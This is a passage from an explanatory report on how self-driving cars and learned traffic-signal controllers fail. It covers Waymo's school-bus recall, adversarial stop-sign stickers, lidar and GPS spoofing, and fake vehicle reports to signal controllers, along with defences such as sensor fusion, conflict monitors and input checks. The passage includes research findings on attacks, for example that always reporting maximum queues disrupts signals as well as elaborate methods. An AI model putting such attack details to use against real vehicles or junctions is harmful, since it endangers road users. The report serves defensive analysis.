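Updates can also break behaviour that used to work. The school-bus fault came from a change to how the software predicted all road users' movements, and that change may well have improved ordinary driving. A test averaged over millions of miles would barely show an error that occurs once in a million miles. To catch the fault, Waymo would have needed to test every release on a large set of school-bus scenes, including ones that earlier versions handled correctly.

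### What do crash rates say about these failures?

Even so, by Waymo's own figures, its driverless cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) adds that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. L.A. Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports a later Waymo figure, covering 170 million miles, that puts its cars at 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians.

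These comparisons can be correct and still leave out nearly everything described in this section. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not raise the crash rate, however close the children were. The car in Salado Creek was empty, so it did not raise the injury rate. By contrast, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. That collision counts as a pedestrian injury, even though a careful human driver might also have hit the child.

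Waymo also chooses when to drive. It has suspended service for floods, protests and a power failure in San Francisco, while many human drivers stayed on the roads. This makes its safety record look better, but probably not by much. If storms accounted for 2% of human driving and 6% of human injury crashes, leaving them out would lower the human crash rate by only about 4%. A selection effect of that size can't explain a gap of 91%. But the figures are weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a storm.

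An average over all miles also doesn't show how software errors repeat across a fleet. One human driver's misjudgment of a school bus doesn't spread to other drivers, but the faulty release of August 2025 went to a whole fleet, so every car running it could make the same mistake in the same situation. The advantage is that a repair can reach the whole fleet too, and Waymo updated all 3,067 cars within 12 days.

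The fairest way to judge Waymo's record with school buses would be to compare the share of encounters in which its cars pass illegally with the share for human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not include the figures. Human drivers may well do it often. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

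## Do altered road signs and spoofed sensors fool vehicles on the road?

Waymo's cars misjudged floods and school buses without anyone trying to fool them. Since at least 2017, researchers have studied whether someone could cause such errors on purpose, and much of the early work was on road signs. In the best-known early attack, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. This adversarial input looked like vandalism to a person, but a model misread the sign.

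News reports in 2017 warned that stickers could confuse self-driving cars, based on experiments that had tested image models rather than cars. By 2024, six published attacks had used a printed pattern to hide or fake a sign in the physical world. The researchers had tried only two of them on a car on the market, each on a single car model with one run per test.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three of the six attacks on four recent cars from best-selling brands in the US. They don't identify the cars but name five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the four cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs (one does both), which makes five pairings of car and sign. The cars' software is secret,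 so the researchers developed each attack on two public models and hoped it would also work on the cars. For each of the 30 combinations of attack, model and pairing, they drove towards the altered sign three times, at 5 mph in bright sunshine.

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which both targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to an unfamiliar model. The reported rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed in every test, while the 2018 sticker attack, which had the lowest rate, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

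The 84 failures across 28 combinations are good evidence that these attacks rarely work on these cars, at least at low speed and in good light. The three failures for any single combination are weak evidence, because an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

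The study also defined success narrowly, as the sign failing to appear on the driver's display. A person drove the car throughout, so the two successes do not show that a car would have driven itself through a junction.

### Signs that the car remembers

Part of the explanation may be that many cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every run. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, which the researchers call spatial memorization.

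It creates a large gap between model-level success, which is how often an attack fools the model in single camera frames, and system-level success, which is whether the car as a whole gets the sign wrong. To hide a sign, the attacker has to fool the model at every moment when the car could memorise it. A fake sign has to fool the model only once. If there are $m$ such moments, and the attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $p_j$ independently of the others, then

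$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_m,$$

$$P(\text{fake sign registers}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_m).$$

Suppose the outcomes at 20 moments are independent. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each moment keeps it hidden throughout with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. A fake sign with a 10% chance of registering at each moment registers at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

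The 20 moments are not really independent, because consecutive frames look alike and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 moments always had the same outcome, the chances would go back to 90% for hiding and 10% for faking. The true chances are somewhere between these figures and those that assume independence.

The number of moments is uncertain too. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 2.2 seconds. One second was long enough for the cars to memorise a sign, but the minimum is unknown, so Wang and colleagues averaged their estimates over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. Over 2.2 seconds, that range gives between about 2 and 45 moments. The 90% attack would succeed about 79% of the time at the low end and 1% at the high end.

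The researchers applied the same reasoning to the three attacks, using printed signs filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. In the table, a "known" model is the one they developed the attack on, and the "unfamiliar" figures are averages over six other models.

| Attack | Frames fooled, known model | Sign stays hidden, known model | Frames fooled, unfamiliar models | Sign stays hidden, unfamiliar models |
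|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (the 2018 stickers) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's success drops the most on the known model because it varies so much with distance. It fooled the model in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, where a car with this kind of memory would very likely register the sign.

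However, memorisation cannot fully explain the 28 failures. One of the four cars kept the sign in memory for no more than 20 seconds, yet all six attacks on it failed. The only car that the attacks fooled did memorise signs. Wang and colleagues describe memorisation only as a potential major factor. Another possible reason is that the cars' models differ too much from the public ones.

The prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one is also untested on cars, because the road tests covered only hiding. By the researchers' calculation, SIB's fake signs would register on unfamiliar models 64.2% of the time, while attempts to hide a real sign would succeed 12.4% of the time. Someone who wants cars to stop for no reason could also put up an ordinary stop sign, so the printed pattern matters mainly if people don't recognise it as a sign and therefore don't think to remove it.

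### How much depends on the model chosen for the test

Even in tests without a car, the same kind of attack can appear highly effective or useless depending on which model it targets. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) point out in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* that many studies keep testing the same few networks, including the small one from the 2018 sticker research. They trained three of these standard networks on two collections of sign images, one American and one German. They then pinned printed stop signs to a wall and moved a camera towards them.

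With the American images, the small network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 100% of the time. With the German collection, which is more than seven times as large, the rate was 2% for an inconspicuous pattern and 39% for a conspicuous one. For another network, the conspicuous pattern's success rate rose from 0% with the American images to 100% with the German ones. A researcher who tested only one of these combinations could therefore have reported a success rate as low as 0% or as high as 100%.

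Success with a digital image was also a poor predictor of success with a printed sign. That second network, trained on American signs, was over 99% confident that a digitally altered stop sign was a speed limit sign, but the printed version never fooled it.

Pavlitska and colleagues also tested five general-purpose image networks, only digitally, and concluded that these are easier to fool. This suggests that the early research overstated the danger to other models. But their 0% results don't prove safety, because they count only cases where the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. A model that gave a different wrong answer would also score 0%.

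### False points and missing objects in lidar scans

A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker with another laser can add false points to the scan, so that the car detects an object that isn't there, or overwhelm the real reflections, so that an object disappears from the scan.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that simply replaying false LiDAR points never made Baidu's Apollo driving software detect an obstacle. A real car seven metres away fills a much wider angle and returns many more points than the attackers could inject. Later attackers calculated where to place a few points to mislead the learned detector most, but the physical tests used stationary or very slow targets at distances of 15 metres or less.

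In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) extended this to 60 km/h and 110 metres. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane. Equipment at the roadside tracked the lidar and tried to make the pedestrian disappear from the scan. The researchers tested two lidars, each with its own learned detector. One of them, the AT128, has pulse fingerprinting, which checks the timing of returning pulses to recognise the lidar's own. The table gives results at 60 km/h.

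| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon lidar: missed without attack | Horizon lidar: attack success | AT128 lidar: missed without attack | AT128 lidar: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
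| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

In the Horizon results, the detector always found the pedestrian between 20 and 40 metres without the attack, but almost never with it. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus 17 metres for every second it takes to react. If it relied on this detector alone, under attack it would find the pedestrian too late to stop.

The AT128 results are less clear. At 20 to 30 metres, the attack succeeded about as often as the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack. If both rates count frames with no detection, the attack made little difference at that distance. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses. Even without an attack, the detector missed the pedestrian half the time at 25 metres, which is a problem in itself.

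Those tests combined a moving sensor with a model, and no software was driving the car. In a separate experiment, the researchers attacked a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, at up to 5 km/h, it drove into the inflatable car. When the researchers injected a false wall in front of the vehicle as it travelled at 15 km/h, it stopped and remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

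This attack succeeded at the system level, though at low speed. The software found objects by Euclidean clustering, a fixed geometric rule that groups nearby points, so the result doesn't really show a learned model failing. The vehicle had an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, which the false-wall attack requires. Newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses, which blocks that attack.

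Sato and colleagues think their attack could very likely cause a serious crash at higher speed. They base this on a fast test without driving software and a slow test with it, but nobody has yet shown the attack working at high speed against driving software. They acknowledge that their equipment is expensive and works only on flat, straight roads, and that robotaxi companies may have their own defences.

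Someone at the roadside who wants to cause a crash could throw a rock instead of trying to fool the vehicle. Sato and colleagues argue that an attacker might want to damage the reputation of driverless cars, and that a crash that looks like the technology's fault would do that better than a broken windscreen. This motive seems plausible for a well-funded attacker, but it does not make the attack likely in ordinary traffic.

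Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference instead of a laser to alter a lidar's output in *PhantomLiDAR*. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors, which need no electronics. Its road tests were at low speed, in clear, dry weather and with one family of lidars, so the danger of sudden braking on a motorway remains untested.

Lidar attacks can also make a car miscalculate its position. Many driverless cars locate themselves by matching the lidar scan to a detailed map. In experiments with ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, for all three matching algorithms it tested. Attacks of this type often fail in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame much of this limitation by coordinating how the false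 lidar points change over time. It also found that the car's motion sensors, which the attacker's laser does not affect, could expose the attack.

### Cameras and satellite positioning

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, describes several ways to disturb a camera without altering the scene. A laser can make a model misread a traffic light, and infrared light can make it detect objects that aren't there. Strong light can distort the model's estimates of distance. Sound at the right frequency can blur the image by shaking the parts that stabilise it.

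All these methods have practical problems. Light has to hit a small lens on a moving car, and its effect changes with the weather and the time of day. Sound has to come from close by, and the sensor's mounting or shielding may block it. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that these attacks are reliable outside the laboratory.

Attackers can also target satellite positioning by forging the signal itself. A receiver that accepts the forged signal calculates a false position. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) distinguishes attacks that gradually steer a car off its route, those that make a stationary car appear to move, and those that make a moving car appear stationary. The last type could cause a sudden stop or a dangerous manoeuvre at a junction.

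Small errors are the hardest to detect, as with false glucose readings that rise at a normal rate. A sudden 50-metre jump in a car's reported position is obviously wrong, but if the false position drifts sideways by 10 centimetres a second, no single reading looks strange. After 18 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 300 metres, the position is off by 1.8 metres, about half a lane.

A car can check for false satellite signals by comparing the satellite position with its own measurements of speed and turning. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes a method that tracks how the disagreement grows. In one dataset, the method detected both changes from normal to false signals within four readings. This is promising, but two changes in recorded data are a very small test.

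A better-informed attacker can avoid much of the disagreement. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) explains that a false track can evade the usual checks if it matches both the car's real movements and the road network. In a city with a regular grid, for example, the false track could run along the next street and turn whenever the car turns. The attacker often needs to know the car's location, route and destination, which may be hard to learn about a stranger's car.

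Forged satellite signals are also imprecise, often by a metre or more, and driverless cars rarely rely on satellites alone, so the evidence here is weaker than for lidar. The two 2026 studies and the 2025 study concern ways to detect false signals and do not report how often a complete car leaves its lane under attack.

### What sensor fusion, maps and tracking protect against

The most obvious protection is sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, because a pedestrian who disappears from the lidar scan may still be visible to the camera. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against a system with fusion. The success rates reported for the other 55 may greatly overstate how often those attacks would work on a car that combines its sensors.

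How well sensor fusion works depends on how the car resolves disagreements between its sensors. Suppose an attacker controls only the lidar, and can hide a pedestrian from it or make it report a wall that isn't there. If the car brakes when either the lidar or the camera reports an obstacle, it will stop for the pedestrian but also for the false wall. If it brakes only when both report one, it will ignore the false wall but hit the pedestrian. Real systems combine their sensors in more complicated ways but face the same trade-off, and the camera helps little if the car gives the lidar much more weight.

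Attackers can also adapt to sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues describe physical objects shaped so that both camera and lidar miss them, and lidar attacks designed so that the false lidar data outweighs the camera data. In a 2020 attack, false satellite signals pushed the position estimate off the road despite fusion. The attack took effect when the other sensors were less reliable.

A map protects against a hidden stop sign if it already includes that sign. Wang and colleagues did not test this, since no map would include temporary signs on a car-park roof. A map helps much less with a new sign or temporary roadworks. It can make matters worse if an attacker has falsified the car's position, because the car then looks up the signs and traffic lights for the wrong place.

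Tracking follows an object from frame to frame and tolerates a few missed detections, so an attacker usually has to hide an object for many frames in a row. A false object has to last long enough for the car to accept it. Keeping an attack going is difficult in practice. In one study in the survey, maintaining a false prediction of another vehicle's movement for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

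Once the car's software has registered a false object, however, tracking can help the attacker. The software may keep tracking the object through frames in which the attack fails, and predict where it will go next. Zhang and colleagues point out that faking an object within five metres of a modern lidar is difficult, but a false vehicle further away can still cause hard braking if the software predicts that it will cross the car's path.

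## How does a learned traffic-signal controller fail when its picture of the traffic is false?

False vehicle data can cause errors in traffic signals as well as in cars, and broken detectors, lost messages and power cuts can disrupt signals just as badly.

### How a signal controller learns

Most learned signal controllers use reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. Li, Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, attacked a controller with a typical design. At each decision, it works as follows:

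1. It receives the state, which consists of the number of vehicles on each stretch of road, a measure of their speeds, the current phase, and how long that phase has lasted.
2. It takes an action, either keeping the current phase or moving to the next one in a fixed order.
3. During training, it then receives a reward, which is higher when the average delay is lower and includes a penalty for changing phase.

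Many controllers choose the action with the highest estimated value. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the coming interval, $r_1$ is the reward for the one after, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the controller decides every 10 seconds, a reward a minute away counts $0.95^6$, or 74%, as much as an immediate one. During training, the program compares each estimate with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action, and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. Other controllers learn the probability of choosing each phase directly.

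Training usually stops before the controller goes into use, so the controller does not learn from wasted green lights. Continued training would not necessarily help, because if the controller calculates its reward from false traffic counts, the reward is also false.

Ordinary adaptive signal systems also respond to measured traffic, but they follow rules and formulas that engineers wrote. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) classes SCOOT and SCATS, two long-established adaptive systems, as traditional methods. There seems to be no public count of signals that run on learned policies. Alibaba's City Brain managed traffic in more than 20 Chinese cities by 2021, but that does not show that a learned policy controlled the signals.

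### Six invented vehicles

Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting on Main Street and 8 on Oak Street. An attacker sends messages that appear to come from six more vehicles on Oak Street, so the controller counts 14 there. If it serves the longer queue, it gives Oak Street the green light, although more vehicles are waiting on Main Street.

This first mistake does little damage. If five vehicles get through in each 10-second green, 15 remain afterwards whichever road goes first. The greater damage comes later, because the invented vehicles never leave. The table shows how many real vehicles remain after each green, assuming no more arrive and ignoring the yellow light.

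| After green number | True counts: Main, Oak | Six invented on Oak: Main, Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12, 8 | 12, 8 |
| 1 | 7, 8 | 12, 3 |
| 2 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 7, 0 |
| 4 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

From the fifth green onwards, the controller compares two real vehicles with six fake ones and keeps giving the green light to an empty road. The two drivers on Main Street have to wait until at least five more join them.

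The controller in this example follows a simple fixed rule, with no learned model, and that is enough to produce the failure. A learned controller might do better if it also received the waiting time of the first vehicle in each queue. It could then learn to release a driver who has waited a long time, though only a test would show whether it had learned this.

### Attacks with invented vehicles

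Haydari, Zhang and Chuah (2021) studied both attacks and defences in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) studied whether drivers could shorten their trips by sending false messages, in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*. They simulated a road network based on Monaco, with 30 learned signals, in the traffic simulator SUMO. Of 493 vehicles, 30 colluded, and each could claim to be up to ten vehicles. The colluders could observe the traffic around the next junction but had no access to the signals' policies.

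After the colluders learned when to lie, their average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2. Everyone else's rose by 62%, from 25.3 seconds to 40.9, though this increase varied a lot between runs. When every colluder instead claimed to be ten vehicles all the time, their average wait fell to 2.0 seconds, which is 94% of the saving from learning. This simpler lie needs no training, whereas Qu and colleagues estimate that 1,000 rounds of training could take at least a year on real roads.

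Invented vehicles can shorten or lengthen the wait on their own road, depending on which quantity the controller uses to choose the green light. Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*, attacked a controller that gives green to the traffic movement with the longest average wait. If five real drivers have each waited 20 seconds, adding five invented vehicles that are still moving would cut the average from 20 seconds to 10, so the real drivers would probably wait longer.

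In one study, an attacker used reinforcement learning to decide how many fake vehicles to add and where, with a limit of two at a time. Waits at the simulated four-way junction averaged less than 10 seconds before the attack and rose sharply on all four approaches during it. The controller followed a written rule, so the study is evidence about the effect of false vehicle data, not about a weakness of learned control.

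Cooperative perception, in which connected automated vehicles share what their sensors detect, lets the signal also receive data on cars that have no radio. It also makes it easier for an attacker to invent many vehicles at once, because a single fake vehicle can report a whole queue of others. Li and colleagues found that this attack increased average delay by 62.5% in early experiments. Their attacker had the same traffic data as the controller but no access to its internal design. Qu and colleagues recommend strict certification of connected vehicles, but proving who sent a message does not prove that the vehicles described in it exist.

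### How much does an attacker need to know?

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, gave the attacker much less information. They trained a controller in SUMO for a junction in Cologne. Every 10 seconds, the controller chooses one of eight phases using the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes. The attacker could observe only one approach and the lights, and could inflate the reported queues in that approach's two lanes.

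The researchers compared several ways of choosing the false numbers. In the most elaborate, the attacker trained a copy of the controller and used it to find the false report that would most disrupt the real controller. The table gives the average wait.

| Attack | Up to 10 invented vehicles per lane | Up to 20 invented vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random numbers | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
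| Copy trained on data from one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Copy trained on data from all approaches | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

Always reporting the maximum, which requires no knowledge of the controller, worked at least as well as the elaborate attacks. In a separate comparison, an attacker with full access to the controller's weights did no better when it could only add vehicles to its own approach. This matches the Monaco result and means that keeping the model secret would offer little protection against this kind of attack.

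With 10 invented vehicles per lane, the wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 seconds to 1.7, while the wait on the other approaches rose from 3.2 seconds to 14.8. The attacker's approach had a green light 66% of the time, up from 46%. Saleh and colleagues also attacked five separately trained controllers, whose average wait rose from 5.4 seconds to 11.9, so the controller in the table was more vulnerable than most.

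A check on how fast a queue can grow might well expose these attacks, because ten vehicles in each of two lanes is a large queue for a junction with an average wait of 5 seconds. The attacker also has to control the whole report for its approach or send messages under many false identities. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could do this alone.

Even under the heavier attack, the learned controller did better than a fixed timetable with no attack, which gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds. The timetable seems weak, though, because the learned controller cut waiting by 86% compared with it, whereas *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* reports 46% less delay than fixed timing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* found reductions of only 11% to 31% compared with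 well-tuned actuated control. With an advantage of that size, an attack that tripled waiting times would leave the learned controller with longer waits than actuated control, unless the actuated signal relied on the same false reports.

### Failed detectors and lost messages

A faulty detector can cause the same mistake as an attacker. If the detector misses five of the 12 vehicles on Main Street, the controller compares seven vehicles there with eight on Oak Street and gives Oak Street the green. The same happens if messages from five connected vehicles on Main Street never arrive.

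*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) simulated detectors that miss some vehicles. Control based only on queue lengths became much worse as the share of missed vehicles on the affected lanes rose. The number of affected lanes mattered much less, possibly because equal errors partly cancel out. If detectors on two roads both miss 30% of vehicles, queues of 12 and 8 vehicles are measured as 8.4 and 5.6, and the controller can still tell which is longer. A controller that combined detector counts with messages from connected vehicles was much less sensitive to missed vehicles.

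*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, trained controllers under ideal conditions and then introduced one problem at a time on ten simulated road networks in the US, Germany and China. Every type of problem worsened performance. The most damaging was a delay of 20 to 60 seconds before a requested phase took effect, because the queues that justified the request may have changed by then.

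Among the sensing problems, failed detectors caused the smallest typical increase in travel time, even though in some tests each lane's detector had a 70% chance of failing. Detectors that covered only a short stretch of road caused the largest increase. But an average can hide serious failures. If one driver in 50 waits an extra five minutes at a lane with a dead detector, average travel time rises by only six seconds.

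Al Rafi and colleagues also tested 18 remedies and found that no remedy for sensing problems helped everywhere. Estimating the true reading from a corrupted one generally worked better than training the controller to be insensitive to corruption. When detectors failed, though, even the best remedy tended to lengthen trips, so a city that installs such a remedy without testing it on its own network could end up worse off.

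### Unusual demand

A controller can also fail when every count is correct but the traffic pattern is unfamiliar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* trained a controller on one pattern of origins and destinations. The controller did well on similar patterns but worse on very different ones, and the study recommends training on a wider variety of traffic.

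That should help with roadworks or a football match, which planners can simulate in advance, but less with an evacuation that nobody thought to simulate. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists unexpected demand first among the challenges for practical use. It describes its work as probably the first systematic attempt to understand this kind of robustness, so there is little research to rely on yet.

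### Dark signals

Signals can go dark because of floods, storms, old equipment or cyberattacks. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *MalLight* that residents of Newark, New Jersey, made 94 complaints about malfunctioning signals at 67 junctions in less than two years.

A learned controller may keep sending vehicles towards a nearby junction whose signals are out, because its reward usually depends only on traffic at its own junction. MalLight trains the working signals around the failed junction to hold vehicles back by adding part of that junction's reward to theirs, with more weight for closer signals. Yang and colleagues tested it in the SUMO traffic simulator on 16 junctions in Hangzhou, one of which had failed signals. The table gives vehicles per hour.

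| Controller | Through the junction: working, dark | Trips completed in the whole network: all working, one dark |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 538, 390 | 2,923, 2,653 |
| IDQN (each signal learns alone) | 676, 387 | 4,554, 4,133 |
| Advanced-PressLight (learned, coordinated) | 752, 561 | 4,745, 4,370 |
| MalLight | 822, 715 | 4,607, 4,416 |

Traffic through the junction fell to about 390 vehicles an hour under both IDQN, the learned controller, and fixed timing. This was a 43% drop for IDQN and a 28% drop for fixed timing. IDQN's drop was larger because it had been handling more traffic, so the difference doesn't show that it is more fragile. IDQN still completed 56% more trips across the network than fixed timing.

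Yang and colleagues report that MalLight reduces the loss of traffic by up to 48.6%, based on a 13% loss at the dark junction compared with 25.3% for Advanced-PressLight. But across the whole network, MalLight completed about 1% more trips than Advanced-PressLight when the signal was dark.

The method also assumes that the system has been told which signals are dark and that detectors at the dark junctions still work, though a power cut could easily disable those detectors too. On a network of 49 junctions in Manhattan, the method performed much worse once more than about 15 signals were dark, presumably because too few working neighbours remained.

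### How far to trust the simulations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Even *Sim2Signal*, which studies the gap between simulation and reality, uses a second simulated environment in place of the real world.

Simulators can also introduce errors that would not occur on a road. In SUMO, an invented vehicle takes up space, and real vehicles brake behind it. Irfan and colleagues therefore deleted invented vehicles once they braked hard. When they reran an earlier attack without this correction, traffic going straight on waited longer, but some of those drivers may have been stuck behind invented vehicles.

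Junctions with failed signals are even harder to simulate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SUMO's simulated drivers do not reproduce the congestion that a failed signal causes. They gave each vehicle a 5% chance of ignoring vehicles already in the junction, and let the resulting collisions block traffic. Their accident counts depend on that setting, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how many crashes a real blackout would cause.

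Comparisons within one simulator are more reliable than the absolute delays. Two studies with different road networks and controllers found that crude false data works about as well as carefully designed false data, so that conclusion is fairly safe. Whether a real attack in Cologne would triple waiting times is much less certain.

Some evidence comes from real equipment, but it doesn't involve learned control. Irfan and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Ghena and colleagues reached a traffic signal controller by radio and could lengthen or shorten its lights. An attacker with that access can change the signal timing directly, without faking vehicles.

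### What the conflict monitor prevents

False counts can cause the controller to give the wrong road a green light, but they should not cause two crossing roads to get one at the same time. A learned policy usually must choose from a fixed list of phases, such as the eight in Cologne, none of which contains conflicting movements. A separate hardware device, the conflict monitor, also guards against software faults. Montgomery County requires a device of this type, called a malfunction management unit.

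The conflict monitor sits in the roadside cabinet and senses the voltage on the wires to the lamps. It compares the lights that are on with a list of permitted combinations, which technicians set in the hardware. If two conflicting greens have power, it cuts off the controller's commands and switches the junction to flashing lights, usually until a technician resets it. It checks the lamps' actual state, so it responds the same way whether the fault comes from a learned policy, false data or a short circuit.

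However, a green light for an empty road is a permitted combination, so none of the false vehicle reports described above would trigger the monitor. The expected harm from false traffic data is therefore mostly delay.

Flashing lights are not completely safe either, because drivers have to judge when to cross. Research on driver behaviour cited by Yang and colleagues found that flashing lights do not remove the danger of a failed signal. How driverless cars should respond to dark or flashing signals is a separate problem that depends on the cars' own fallback.

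Delay can also be dangerous, especially for someone waiting for an ambulance. An ambulance can often go through a red light, but not through a road full of stationary vehicles. In Cologne, the lighter attack added 11.6 seconds to the average wait on the other approaches. If an ambulance lost that much time at each of ten junctions, it would arrive almost two minutes late. The delay could be shorter where signals turn green for approaching ambulances, or longer where queues block the whole road.

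## How can a device detect that an input is attacked, faulty or unfamiliar?

A conflict monitor does not detect false traffic counts. Detecting them requires a runtime monitor on the input side, which is a separate check that runs while the device works and flags data or decisions that the device should not trust. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that such monitors have to cover the sensor data, the data path, and the model and its outputs, and that they have to detect both odd single inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. For example, a white camera frame can be detected on its own, but an analyser that reads slightly low can be detected only from the results of many patients.

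### Limits and predictions

The simplest checks set limits on a signal's range and rate of change. They catch broken wires and crude tampering, but a slow false rise in glucose readings can evade them. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), which proposes a detector for connected medical devices, sorts falsified signals into four shapes. The table shows how simple limits would respond to each.

| Shape of the false signal | Range limit | Rate-of-change limit |
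|---|---|---|
| Sudden spike | Catches it if the value is extreme | Catches it if the jump is large |
| Stuck value | Misses it | Misses it, because nothing changes |
| Gradual drift | Catches it only once the value is extreme | Misses it if the drift is slow |
| Constant offset | Misses it unless the total leaves the range | Can catch only the first jump |

Detecting a stuck value requires the opposite check, an alarm for a signal that varies too little. Ohio's traffic signal controllers do this by logging detectors that send constant calls.

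A tighter check predicts the next reading and looks at the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction:

$$r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t, \qquad \text{with an alarm when } |r_t| > c.$$

If a patient has injected insulin and eaten nothing, their glucose should be falling, so a rise of 10 mg/dL in five minutes is suspicious. The same rise after lunch would be normal.

How well the check works depends on the information used to make the prediction. If the model only extends the recent trend, a false rise of 10 mg/dL per reading produces one large residual, and then the model predicts the false trend. A physiological model that also uses meals and insulin doses would keep producing large residuals, unless the attacker had timed the rise to follow a meal.

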